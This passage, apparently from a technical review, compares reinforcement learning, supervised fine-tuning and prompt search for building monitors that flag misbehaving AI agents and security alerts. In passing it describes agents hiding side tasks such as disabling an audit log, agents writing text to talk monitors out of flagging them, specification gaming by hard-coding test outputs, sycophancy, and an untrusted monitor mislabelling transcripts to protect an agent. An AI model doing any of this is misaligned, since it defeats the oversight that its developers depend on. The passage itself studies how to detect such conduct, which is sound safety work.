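Training used the simple reward described earlier, which depended only on whether a rollout's score fell on the correct side of 50. The instructions divided the scale into four bands, from "clean" below 25 to "problematic" above 75, but the bands did not affect the reward, so a score of 51 on a bad transcript received the same reward as a score of 99.

To turn rewards into weight changes, Martin and Roger used CISPO, an algorithm that the company MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). It differs from GRPO in how it handles stale rollouts. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often take several update steps on each batch. After the first step, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the text. For each token, the ratio

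$$r_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

measures how far the two have drifted apart, where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$. GRPO stops learning from a token once this ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. MiniMax found that the tokens it lost this way were often rare words such as "However" and "Wait", with which a model turns back to check its own reasoning. CISPO caps the ratio at some value $c$ and keeps every token:

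$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \min(r_{i,t},\,c)\; A_i \,\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here $A_i$ is the rollout's reward compared with the rest of its group, as in GRPO, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the group. The capped ratio acts as a fixed weight, so no gradient flows through it.

Suppose a correct rollout on the billing transcript contains the sentence "Wait, why did it touch the audit log?", and the first update raises the probability of "Wait" from 2% to 3%, a ratio of 1.5. With a limit of 1.2, that word would contribute nothing more to GRPO's updates from this batch, while CISPO would keep reinforcing it with a weight of 1.2. In MiniMax's own test, on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched the GRPO variant DAPO in half the training steps.

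That test is weak evidence about monitors. MiniMax took 16 rounds of updates on each batch, and the cap matters when a batch is reused like this. If a developer takes only one step per batch, the ratios are always 1, so the cap has no effect.

### Label SFT kept pace with RL

With reasoning turned on at test time, label SFT improved the monitor about as much as RL did, and label SFT followed by RL did best. Label SFT also improved the monitor when it gave an immediate one-token verdict and when its scores were averaged over several reasoned answers.

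The training objectives gave no reason to expect this result. The label SFT monitor never saw a reasoned answer in training, yet it performed as well as a monitor that reasoned about these same transcripts during training and was rewarded for judging them correctly.

This result is limited evidence against RL, because the RL monitor may be undertrained or badly tuned. Martin and Roger write that "our reinforcement learning setup is minimal", and that a wider sweep over algorithms and settings might find cases where starting from label SFT helps less. They found that label SFT's performance was highly sensitive to its learning rate, which sets how large each update is, and that the best value differed between data mixes. There is no reason to think RL is less sensitive. The result is best read as showing that lightly tuned RL roughly equals label SFT on this task. That is useful to a developer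 with limited time, but it doesn't show that RL has nothing to add.

The combined recipe is better evidence, and it favours using both supervised fine-tuning and RL. The warm start used the same ControlArena training set as the RL that followed, so the combined monitor had no extra labels. Its reward was higher than the cold-started run's from beginning to end. The warm start could have made the monitor so consistent that RL had nothing left to compare, but that evidently did not happen here.

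The reward curves come from the training transcripts, so on their own they could reflect better memorisation. The warm start is worth copying because of the ranking on the held-out environments.

The experiment tested only one form of supervised training, label SFT. It didn't test training a monitor on a stronger model's written rationales, or on the monitor's own correct answers through rejection sampling. Either might have closed the gap to the combined recipe without any RL.

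### Why one-token training improved the reasoning

Martin and Roger sampled eight reasoned answers per transcript from the model before and after label SFT and checked how often the reasoning mentioned the side task. The untrained model mentioned it sporadically. After training, when the model found a transcript's side task, it did so in nearly all of the eight answers.

Training also made the monitor less likely to describe the side task and then give the transcript a low score anyway. On the billing transcript, this mistake would be writing "the agent also switched off the audit log" but treating it as routine maintenance. Scores on harmless transcripts also rose slightly but stayed well below 50.

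So Qwen3-8B could already find many of these side tasks some of the time, and label SFT made it do so reliably. This interpretation also helps explain why label SFT tied with RL. If both methods mostly make an existing skill more reliable on this task, the one that needs less compute may achieve most of the possible improvement. The two methods might perform differently on misbehaviour that the untrained model never recognises in any rollout, but this experiment doesn't isolate such cases.

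Tests on summaries support the same conclusion. Martin and Roger asked the models to summarise transcripts. Another model, which was given the true side task, then judged whether each summary mentioned that task and whether it presented it as suspicious or as a normal part of the job. Label SFT on agent transcripts made summaries more likely both to mention the side task and to present it as suspicious, although the model had never trained on writing summaries. Training on a different task, spotting chats in which a user wants help with cybercrime, raised only the second rate, so the monitor became more likely to call a side task suspicious but no better at finding one. Label SFT on agent transcripts could be useful to operators who condense long transcripts before judging them, because it is easier to define a reward for a correct label than for a good summary.

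Part of the effect may be specific to hybrid models like Qwen3, in which the same network can either answer immediately or reason first. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that when researchers ran RL on hybrid models with reasoning off, much of the improvement came from reasoning behaviour appearing in the non-reasoning mode. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* describes a similar spillover, in which RL on inputs stripped of reasoning also helped once reasoning was turned back on.

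Martin and Roger ran most of their experiments on the Qwen3 family, so the evidence for other models is limited. They did try label SFT on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight 20-billion-parameter model, which has no mode for answering without reasoning. When forced to answer immediately, it initially performed close to random guessing or worse, and label SFT improved it a lot. With reasoning on, the gains were small, and clearest on BB2 Firewall, a harder set of agent transcripts from another project. They call these results preliminary. I would conclude only that the spillover to reasoning isn't confined to Qwen3 and may well be weaker in other models.

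### Training on a neighbouring task

Labelled transcripts of misbehaving agents are scarce, so Martin and Roger tested how well other classification data could replace them. They trained separate monitors on three unrelated datasets: 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative, about 50,000 chats in which a user may be seeking help with chemical weapons, and about 50,000 in which a user may be seeking help with cybercrime.

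A language model wrote the cybercrime chats. It first wrote ten descriptions of users and 200 scenarios, half with requests a moderator should block and half with requests a moderator should allow. It then wrote conversations in batches of 15 for combinations of user and scenario, 53,333 conversations in all. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, graded each one against the written policy, and 46,623 passed. The prompts specified clear-cut cases and discouraged ambiguous ones.

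Cybercrime chats transferred best, and training on them alone recovered a large part of the improvement from training on agent transcripts. With reasoning on, this training raised Qwen3-8B's AUC from 0.84 to 0.94, so the chance that a random harmless transcript is ranked as more suspicious than a random bad one fell from 16% to 6%. The monitor had seen no agents in training, only short conversations in which the user was the suspect. In the agent transcripts, the user is innocent and any wrongdoing is by the model doing the work.

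The same training helped on another 1,500 reasoning traces from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In each trace, a model answers a biology question, and in some it also works on an unrelated mathematics problem. Martin and Roger first removed the traces in which Claude Opus 4.5 could not find the mathematics even when told what both tasks were, so the set leaves out the hardest cases.

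Nearby data still helped when a developer already had some agent transcripts. Martin and Roger held the number of agent transcripts fixed and added increasing numbers of cybercrime chats. Performance was still rising at the largest mix, which had 14 chats for every agent transcript, so the added chats had not turned the monitor into a mere cybercrime classifier.

They also checked whether the gains depended on surface details. Rewording the classification prompt at test time made no difference, and neither did asking for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0". The trained monitor was more consistent between the two answer formats than the untrained one.

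Robustness to manipulation also transferred, though how well depended on the learning rate. An agent can write text in its own messages to persuade the monitor that its actions are harmless, and the untrained model was very vulnerable to this. Martin and Roger added such text to the user's messages in the cybercrime chats, trained on those chats, and then tested on BashBench transcripts with similar text in the agent's messages. The trained monitor was much more robust, although both the subject matter and the position of the text had changed. At a well-chosen learning rate, training without manipulative examples gave nearly the same robustness, and the main benefit of including them was that a wider range of rates worked. The test attacks also resembled the training attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would resist new kinds of manipulation.

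### Labels from the monitor itself

Martin and Roger also tried doing without true labels. Their method exploits the gap between the monitor's two modes:

1. The monitor reads each training transcript, reasons about it, and gives a verdict.
2. Label SFT trains the monitor to give that verdict immediately, as a single token.
3. The updated monitor labels the transcripts afresh, again with reasoning, and the cycle repeats.

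This can improve the monitor because reasoned verdicts are more accurate than immediate ones, so the labels in the second step are better than the answers they replace. Label SFT also improves reasoning, so the next round of labels should be better still. Over successive rounds, the monitor approached the performance of one trained on true labels, in all three ways of running it.

If the result holds up, labels are less of a bottleneck than they seem, at least where the untrained monitor is already decent. However, the procedure can't correct an error that the monitor makes every time it reasons, and only teaches the monitor to make that error faster. In ordinary traffic, where misbehaviour is rare, false alarms could also easily make up most of the "bad" labels, and the next round would train on them. A developer would need some other way to find transcripts rich in misbehaviour before starting.

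Martin and Roger did not test the method on harder, more realistic problems. They suggest that it could improve a trusted monitor (one that developers are confident isn't working against them), but probably not an untrusted one. An untrusted model could mislabel transcripts to protect the agent, and the training would then entrench those labels.

### Overflowing and sticking

Training on a single classification task produced two failures that ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal. Both concern the written instructions.

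Overflowing means flagging content outside the category that the prompt describes. After training on cybercrime chats, the monitor began to flag chats about chemical weapons and misinformation, even though the prompt covered only cybercrime. Those chats are also harmful, but an operator who runs separate monitors for separate policies, with different people handling the alarms, needs each monitor to flag only violations of its own policy.

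Sticking is a worse failure, in which a monitor learns to answer one question about a kind of text and keeps answering it after the question has changed. When Martin and Roger kept the cybercrime chats but replaced the question with "Is the user French?", the trained monitor still marked those chats as positive.

Both failures can easily arise when every training example has the same instructions. A monitor that uses the instructions and one that has only learned the boundary between the two classes then reach the same loss, so label SFT doesn't favour the first. RL on a single prompt would have the same weakness, because its reward doesn't distinguish between them either. The failures are also easy to miss, because a model can do well on a general test of following instructions and still ignore a new question about familiar data. After training on 42,000 cybercrime chats, Qwen3-8B scored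 0.856 on IFEval, a standard test of this kind, compared with 0.854 before, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, changed just as little.

This reduces the main convenience of a monitor that takes written instructions, which is that a developer can edit a paragraph when the rules for agents change, as they often do. If the monitor is stuck, the edit has no effect, and this may go unnoticed because the monitor still returns plausible verdicts.

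Martin and Roger addressed both failures by also training the monitor on general instruction-following data, in which the prompts vary and the answers have to follow them. This largely fixed the failures and kept most of the improvement in classification. However, an ordinary instruction-following answer in their data is about 4,000 tokens long, while a verdict is a single token. If a batch contains as many verdicts as ordinary answers and every token counts equally, the verdicts make up about 0.025% of the weight in the loss, and the classification training has almost no effect.

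They found two ways around this. One is to multiply the loss on verdicts by 125, which would raise their share in the same batch to about 3%. The other is to finish the classification training before starting the instruction training, so that the two never share a batch. With that order, the improvement from only 5,000 classification samples survived training on 200,000 instruction samples.

This training order worked much better on Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the family, than on the 8-billion-parameter version, though Martin and Roger ran it only once on the large model because of the cost. A small monitor seems to forget its classification training more easily, so its developer would do well to measure classification again after the instruction training and to include a few prompts with entirely different questions about the same transcripts.

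## A direct comparison on attack types kept out of training

Martin and Roger tested their monitors in new environments but kept one definition of wrongdoing. Canale went further by withholding whole types of attack from training. RL made a small model miss more of those attacks, while extra supervised training made it miss fewer. The model triages security alerts in a simulated company, deciding which ones a human analyst should see, rather than monitoring AI agents. The paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so its results deserve some caution until somebody repeats them.

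### The alerts and the training

The simulated company has 200 employees and systems modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. It produces about 415,000 log events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency privileges during a real incident.

Conventional detectors combine suspicious events into alerts. The model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as the employee's role and usual working hours. It outputs a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", along with a confidence, a list of the events it relied on and a short summary. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert, so no analyst sees it. Closing an alert about a real attack counts as a miss, and leaving a harmless alert open counts as a false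 positive.

Canale trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,208 alerts from ten simulated worlds. About 57% of the alerts concerned attacks. The supervised stage made one pass through the data. Each target contained the right verdict, the identifiers of the attack's events, a stock summary and a confidence fixed at 0.9. No teacher explained the verdicts, so this is closer to label SFT than to rationale SFT. GRPO then continued from the supervised model, using 320 prompts with eight rollouts each.

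The verdict earned most of the reward:

| Verdict | Alert about an attack | Harmless alert |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

The reward also depended on the events the model cited. It fell by the share of cited identifiers that were absent from the evidence and rose by half the share that belonged to the attack. For example, if the model sends an attack to review and cites four events, two from the attack and one invented, it earns 0.5 for the review decision, loses 0.25 for the invented event and gains 0.25 for the two attack events, for a total of 0.5.

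The required answer format puts the verdict first, so the model cannot reason before giving it. Based on the training objectives, RL should do little to improve a monitor of this kind.

### Attack types the model had seen

In the first experiment, training covered every attack type. The test used 345 alerts from three new worlds, 186 about attacks and 159 harmless.

| Model | Attack alerts wrongly closed | Harmless alerts closed |
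|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 84.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, prompted | 45.2% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 26.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT and GRPO | 15.6% | 96.9% |

Supervised training turned a model that closed nearly every alert into one that beat Google's commercial Gemini flash-lite. After GRPO, the model wrongly closed 21 fewer attack alerts but left two more harmless ones open. This looks like a good result for RL, but it comes from one training run. The prompted models are also a weak baseline, because they received one general paragraph of instructions that never described the company's attack types.

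### Attack types the model had not seen

For the second experiment, Canale left out of training the ten attack types added to the simulator last. Only four of them produce alerts that reach the model: emergency access without an incident, a code change submitted without review, a machine whose start-up software doesn't match its expected measurements, and a personal job that loads a production AI model. These four account for 83 test alerts. The test also used the 170 alerts about familiar attacks and the same 159 harmless ones.

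All six GRPO runs started from the same one-epoch supervised model. The last column shows how many of the 320 prompt groups gave GRPO a training signal.

| Model | Familiar attacks closed | Held-out attacks closed | Harmless alerts closed | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one epoch | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% | n/a |
| SFT, two epochs | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% | n/a |
| GRPO, run 1 | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% | 18 |
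| GRPO, run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% | 31 |
| GRPO, run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% | 23 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 28 |
| GRPO, run 2 with a five-fold miss penalty | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% | 39 |
| GRPO, run 3 with a five-fold miss penalty | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% | 23 |

Every GRPO run closed more harmless alerts than the model it started from, but also missed more attacks, both familiar and new, so the monitors did not simply specialise in familiar attacks. A second supervised epoch cut misses on both kinds of attack and closed almost the same share of harmless alerts. Five of the six GRPO runs missed more of the 83 held-out attacks than the prompted flash-lite, a commercial model, which closed 54% of them. The prompted Qwen3-4B closed all 83.

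The held-out result depends heavily on one attack type, emergency access without an incident, which makes up 56 of the 83 alerts. The one-epoch model closed 25 of these 56 and the two-epoch model closed 10, while GRPO with the original miss penalty closed between 41 and 55. In run 2, nearly all of the increase over the starting model came from this type.

Emergency access may also be an unusually hard attack type to detect when it is left out of training. The simulator's harmless activity includes emergency access during real incidents, and the prompt warns that such use is common. With the attack version removed, any remaining training examples of emergency access are likely to be harmless, so a model could easily learn to treat it as a sign of harmless activity. But a second pass over the same data should then have strengthened that association, and it didn't.

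### A change of threshold or a loss of accuracy

An AUC would help to show whether GRPO only raised the model's threshold for flagging an attack or also made it worse at recognising attacks. But every trained model outputs a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, a value copied from the supervised targets, so there is no score for ranking the alerts.

The error rates still allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the hidden suspicion scores follow two normal curves of equal width, one for attacks and one for harmless alerts. A single catch rate $c$ and false-positive rate $f$ then determine the AUC:

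$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z(c)-z(f)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is its inverse. On held-out attacks, the one-epoch model has $c = 0.639$ and $f = 0.107$, which gives an AUC of about 0.87.

On familiar attacks, the estimate is 0.96 for the one-epoch model and between 0.96 and 0.98 for the GRPO runs, so GRPO seems to have moved the threshold and changed little else. On held-out attacks, five of the six GRPO runs fall to between 0.78 and 0.85, and the sixth rises to 0.92, so GRPO probably also reduced accuracy somewhat on new attacks. The two-epoch model has the highest estimates, 0.99 on familiar attacks and 0.95 on held-out ones. These estimates are imprecise, since run 1 left only two harmless alerts open and one more or fewer would shift its estimate noticeably.

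A higher threshold can be a worthwhile trade where attacks are rare. Run 2 roughly halved the false-positive rate, from 10.7% to 5.0%, while its miss rate on familiar attacks rose from 10.6% to 14.1%. With rare attacks, that would about double the share of alarms that are correct. However, the same model missed more than half of the held-out attacks, which an operator who tested only on familiar attacks would not have discovered.

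### Whether the reward explains the shift

Canale suggests that GRPO learned to close alerts because the reward made closing pay. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert concerns an attack. Leaving the citation terms aside, the expected rewards are

$$\text{benign: } 1-2p \qquad \text{needs review: } 0.5p \qquad \text{malicious: } 1.5p-0.5$$

Closing an alert earns more on average than sending it to review when $1 - 2p > 0.5p$, or $p < 0.4$. If an alert has a 30% chance of being an attack, closing it earns 0.4 on average and sending it to review earns 0.15, but few security teams would want to discard such an alert. "Needs review" is the best answer only when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.5, so this reward gives the model little incentive to ask for review.

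On this hypothesis, detection drops most on held-out attacks because the model gives unfamiliar attacks the lowest $p$. The constant confidence makes this impossible to check directly, but the hypothesis has some support because GRPO moved the miss rates in the two experiments towards a similar range from opposite directions. With all attack types in training, misses fell from 27% to 16%. With ten types left out, misses on familiar types rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%.

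There is also a reason to doubt the hypothesis. A well-calibrated supervised model that picks the likelier of "malicious" and "benign" closes an alert when $p$ is below 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 is more cautious, so the reward alone should have led to fewer closures. The hypothesis holds only if the one-epoch model overestimated the chance of an attack. It may have done so, since it left 11% of harmless alerts open, compared with 2% for the supervised model trained on all types.

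The two one-epoch models had nearly the same training data, yet one closed 27% of attack alerts and the other 11% on largely the same test set. One epoch of SFT can evidently leave similar models with quite different thresholds. Canale repeated GRPO six times but always from the same supervised model, which is a weakness in the design because the runs show only how much GRPO varies from that starting point. The two-epoch result also comes from one model, and Canale chose between one and two epochs using the test alerts.

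### Two attempts to restrain GRPO

The first attempt used a KL term, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a coefficient of 0.04, the monitor still closed 71% of held-out attacks. A stronger penalty might have limited the shift, but it would also have limited anything useful the monitor could learn from GRPO.

The other attempt raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5. Closing an alert is then worthwhile only when $p$ is below about 0.15, so misses should have dropped sharply if the incentive was causing them. They fell from 57% to 43% of held-out attacks with one random seed and rose from 68% to 70% with the other. Misses on familiar attacks barely changed.

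This is a poor test of the hypothesis, because GRPO's normalisation largely cancels the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of the eight rollouts on an attack send it to review and one closes it as benign, the closure gets a value of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The penalty's size does matter when there is a third reward level, but it has little effect on closures. If four rollouts answer "malicious", three "needs review" and one "benign", raising the penalty from 1 to 5 moves the closure only from −2.30 to −2.46. It also raises "needs review" from −0.09 to +0.21 and lowers "malicious" from +0.65 to +0.46, so its main effect is to favour "needs review" over "malicious".

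After supervised training, the model's rollouts usually agreed, so only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups gave a signal. The outcome of each run therefore depended on a few dozen alerts, which helps explain why the runs differ so much. The run with the fewest useful groups closed the most held-out attacks, and the run with the most useful groups closed the fewest. More signal may have kept the model closer to sensible behaviour. It is also possible that drifting towards closing every alert made the model's answers more uniform, which left fewer useful groups. Six runs are too few to tell these explanations apart.

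### The models in a complete pipeline

Canale also placed trained models at the end of a complete detection pipeline. The pipeline's detectors found 127 attacks across three simulated worlds. Fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, so the other 25 depended on the model. An attack usually triggers several alerts, and it is missed only if the model closes all of them.

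| Final model | Attacks erased, of 25 | Attack alerts closed, of 395 | Harmless alerts closed, of 87 | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one epoch, all types | 15 | 271 | 83 | 2.2 |
| SFT and GRPO, all types | 4 | 118 | 55 | 7.5 |
| SFT, two epochs, ten types left out | 0 | 35 | 39 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 4, prompted | 0 | 109 | 61 | 5.8 |

GRPO beats one epoch of SFT here. This seems to contradict the held-out experiment because both models come from the first experiment, where training covered every attack type and GRPO made the model close fewer alerts. None of the GRPO models that closed 43% to 86% of held-out attacks ran in the pipeline. The two-epoch model was trained without the ten held-out types, so the table doesn't compare the three recipes on equal terms.

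Much of the GRPO model's advantage comes from leaving alerts open more often. It left 37% of the harmless alerts open, against 5% for the one-epoch model, and the rough AUC estimate is lower after GRPO (0.73 against 0.80). The two-epoch model leaves alerts open even more often, and its AUC estimate is 0.81. All three do worse than in the earlier tests, perhaps because this pipeline builds its alerts differently from the one that supplied the training data.

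A model that erases none of 25 attacks could still have a true erasure rate of about one in ten. Gemini 4 also had a perfect score on these three worlds, but then erased four attacks on three new ones, where Canale did not test the small models. At about 80 alerts a day, the commercial model was also cheaper. It cost around $2 for two simulated days, while reserving a graphics processor for a local model would cost about $190. The small model makes sense mainly where the data isn't allowed to leave the company.

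### Whether a better reward or more data would reverse the result

A different reward could probably reverse the shift. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient, first with SFT on a teacher's written reasoning and then with GRPO on hard cases. It tested them on drugs left out of training. After GRPO, ten of the twelve models caught more unsafe prescriptions than after SFT alone, and seven raised more false alarms. ShieldGemma-2B's false-positive rate rose from 15% to 40%. Qwen3-4B's fell from 25% to 13%, but it caught slightly fewer unsafe prescriptions.

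GRPO therefore has no built-in tendency to label things harmless. How often a monitor trained with it does so depends on the reward, the training cases and the base model. However, a new drug is a milder test than a new attack type, because the 17 risk categories stay the same.

Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, trained a model to decide whether to show an advertisement in a conversation. They set a penalty of 2 for an unwelcome advertisement and 1 for a missed opportunity, and skipped GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If Canale had also skipped the division, the closure's value in the example with one closure among seven reviews would have gone from −1.31 to −4.81 as the penalty rose from 1 to 5. But preserving the size of a penalty doesn't guarantee a better model. *GDPO* (2026), which studies how to combine several rewards, reports that removing the division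 improved neither convergence nor final performance in its tests.

The citation bonus may also need fixing. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that under graded rewards, GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer just because the rest of its group is worse. If all eight rollouts wrongly close an attack alert, a closure that cites the attack's own events scores −0.5 and one that cites irrelevant events scores −1. GRPO then makes the better-cited wrong verdict more likely. Giving the bonus only for correct verdicts would prevent this.

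Collecting more RL data would take a lot of compute. At the observed rate of useful groups, getting 320 groups with a signal would take roughly 2,600 to 5,700 prompts, each with eight rollouts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid most of those rollouts by predicting which prompts the model will sometimes get wrong before it generates any answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) recovers a signal from groups in which every answer is right. One of its methods adds imaginary zero-reward answers when computing the group average, so that all the real answers count as better than average. For a monitor that gives its verdict first, this is close to doing more SFT on correct answers, and it would be simpler to run a second epoch of SFT.

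*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes having the model continue from the opening of a failed answer. That suits long reasoning, where the model can still recover, but in this triage format the opening already contains the wrong verdict.

The model also can't learn what a new kind of attack looks like from extra rollouts on familiar alerts. Alerts about a wider range of attacks could help, but they would help SFT too. RL would have to beat the two-epoch model, which missed 13% of held-out attacks with an 11% false-positive rate. The obvious next experiment is to run GRPO from that model. That run would probably start with even fewer useful groups, so it would need harder alerts. An experimenter could compare the two models at the same false-positive rate by using the probability of the verdict to compute a suspicion score.

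## Experiments that compare prompting with supervised training

Canale's prompted model had only brief instructions, so better instructions might have produced some of the improvement that came from supervised training. Experiments that vary both the prompt and the weights show more clearly what supervised training adds.

### Misses and false alarms among prompted monitors

AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in January 2026, contains 3,010 test cases in 1,505 pairs. Each pair consists of a bad answer and a harmless answer to the same task, so a monitor can't do well by judging the task alone. The cases cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

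- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases), such as code with a security hole or help with a harmful request.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases), in which a model drops a correct answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a user's claim to be certain of a different one.
- Specification gaming (876 cases), in which a model exploits a flaw in the way its work will be scored, for example by hard-coding the outputs that a test expects.

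Yang and colleagues gave the same instructions to 22 models, 12 proprietary and 10 open-weight. The correlation between miss rate and false-positive rate was −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The correlation would be positive if the models differed only in skill, which suggests that much of the difference between them lies in how readily they flag. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged a large share of the harmless answers, while Qwen3-0.6B raised fewer false alarms but missed a lot. Skill still varied, since many models did worse than some other model on both rates, and most of the best-balanced monitors were proprietary.

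Qwen3-4B comes in two versions, one that answers immediately (Instruct) and one that reasons first (Thinking). The Instruct version missed far more misbehaviour than the Thinking version, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its lack of reasoning. This is plausible, especially for sycophancy, where every bad case ends in a wrong answer and a monitor that works through the problem can notice the error. But the two versions were also trained differently, and DeepSeek's reasoning model missed about as much as its general-purpose model. Given how much delay reasoning adds, a developer should therefore test whether it helps the particular model.

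Changing the prompt also changed both error rates. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts: one that required only a verdict, one that also required quoted evidence, and one with a few solved examples. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Verdict only | Quoted evidence | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 18%, 48% |
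| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 22%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 11%, 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 30%, 29% |

For the first three models, the evidence prompt reduced misses but increased false alarms. The rough AUC estimate used for Canale's results falls slightly for each of them (from 0.84 to 0.82 for Gemini). The prompt therefore seems only to have made them flag more readily, even though its instructions were to be conservative and to pass a case when the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues suggest that having to find quotations encourages a monitor to read too much into harmless text. Quotation also does little to help a monitor detect misbehaviour spread through a long argument. DeepSeek-V3 missed slightly more sycophancy with the evidence prompt than without it.

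Yang and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering mainly shifts the balance between false alarms and misses. Qwen3-14B, the one clearly small model in the table, is an exception. Quoted evidence lowered both of its error rates, raising its estimated AUC from 0.72 to 0.80, and solved examples reduced its false alarms without adding misses. One model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that small monitors may gain more from a better prompt than large ones do.

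None of these prompts was strong. The verdict-only and evidence prompts told the monitor to carry out a safety audit but didn't say which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, so the scores depend partly on how each model interprets "misbehaviour". Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 29%, is far too high for transcripts that are nearly all harmless.

### What prompt search gained on new data

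Storf and colleagues searched harder for good prompts. They used 2,000 synthetic transcripts for the search, then tested the prompts on the 7,500 ControlArena transcripts, the collection from which Martin and Roger drew their data. Their main monitors were large proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), so the scores don't carry over directly to small monitors.

Half of the synthetic transcripts came from a method called STRIDE, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a whole transcript at once and revised it until another model rated it realistic. The other half came from Gloom, in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent and another made up the output of its tools. For both methods, a model then confirmed that the intended misbehaviour was present. This was much easier than the monitor's task because the checking model was told what the agent was supposed to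 do wrong.

Storf and colleagues scored monitors by the area under the curve for false-positive rates up to 20%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and a random one gets 0.1. A minimal prompt, a single sentence asking for a suspicion score from 1 to 10, got 0.735 on the ControlArena transcripts. For light tuning, they wrote 15 prompts, 12 of them with the help of language models, and kept the one that did best on each set of synthetic transcripts, Gloom and STRIDE. On ControlArena, the prompt chosen on Gloom got 0.863 and the one chosen on STRIDE got 0.889. Most of the available improvement therefore came from trying 15 prompts, and it carried over to transcripts from real test environments.

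Further work on the prompt achieved little. In one procedure, the researchers read the monitor's errors, looked at the reasoning of other monitors that judged those cases correctly, and wrote five versions of a new instruction, from a mild hint to a strict rule. They kept the best version and repeated the process up to three times. Starting from the minimal prompt, the procedure reached 0.895, the highest test score. When they started from the best of the 15 prompts, the improvement on Gloom's transcripts did not carry over to ControlArena. Refining the best prompt brought a statistically significant gain on STRIDE, the only such case.

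Storf and colleagues describe correcting a monitor through its prompt as whack-a-mole, because an instruction that fixed one kind of error tended to cause another. If a developer tells a monitor to treat deleted files as more suspicious, it rates every transcript in which an agent deletes a file as more suspicious, even when the user requested the deletion.

They also used GEPA, an algorithm in which a second language model reads the monitor's failures and rewrites its prompt. One of the resulting prompts was more than a page long and included advice on content moderation, recruitment and resource allocation. These topics have little to do with ControlArena's tasks, which are mostly about code, cloud systems and office tools. GEPA had evidently fitted the prompt to the subjects of the synthetic transcripts.

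The narrowness of the synthetic data doesn't fully explain the plateau. Storf and colleagues also chose and refined a prompt on 1,000 ControlArena transcripts they had set aside, and it scored only 0.81 on the test set. They did only one round of refinement, and the transcripts covered only some of the environments, so a longer search might have done better.

The form of the answer mattered more than the wording of the instructions. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a yes-or-no verdict scored about 0.27, the average of five verdicts about 0.50, and a score from 1 to 10 about 0.91. Part of this gap comes from the metric. A yes-or-no monitor has only one false-positive rate, and if that rate is above 20%, the only way to lower it below 20% is to discard some of the alarms at random. But an operator with too many alarms would have the same problem. A developer who can read the probability of the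 verdict token, as Martin and Roger did, gets a graded score from a one-word answer.

### Prompt search against fine-tuning on the same model

Storf and colleagues compared prompt search with SFT on one model, Kimi K2.6, using the same synthetic transcripts and test set for both. They chose this large open-weight model because the companies behind the proprietary monitors screen fine-tuning data and rejected transcripts about scheming. The table gives the partial AUC in each environment, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

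| Method | BashBench | AgentDojo | Infrastructure-as-Code | RogueEval | SHADE Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 0.977 | 0.731 | 0.922 | 0.433 | 0.479 | 0.71 |
| Best of 15 prompts | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.749 | 0.784 | 0.89 |
| Human refinement | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.89 |
| GEPA | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.655 | 0.833 | 0.88 |
| SFT | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.737 | 0.826 | 0.90 |

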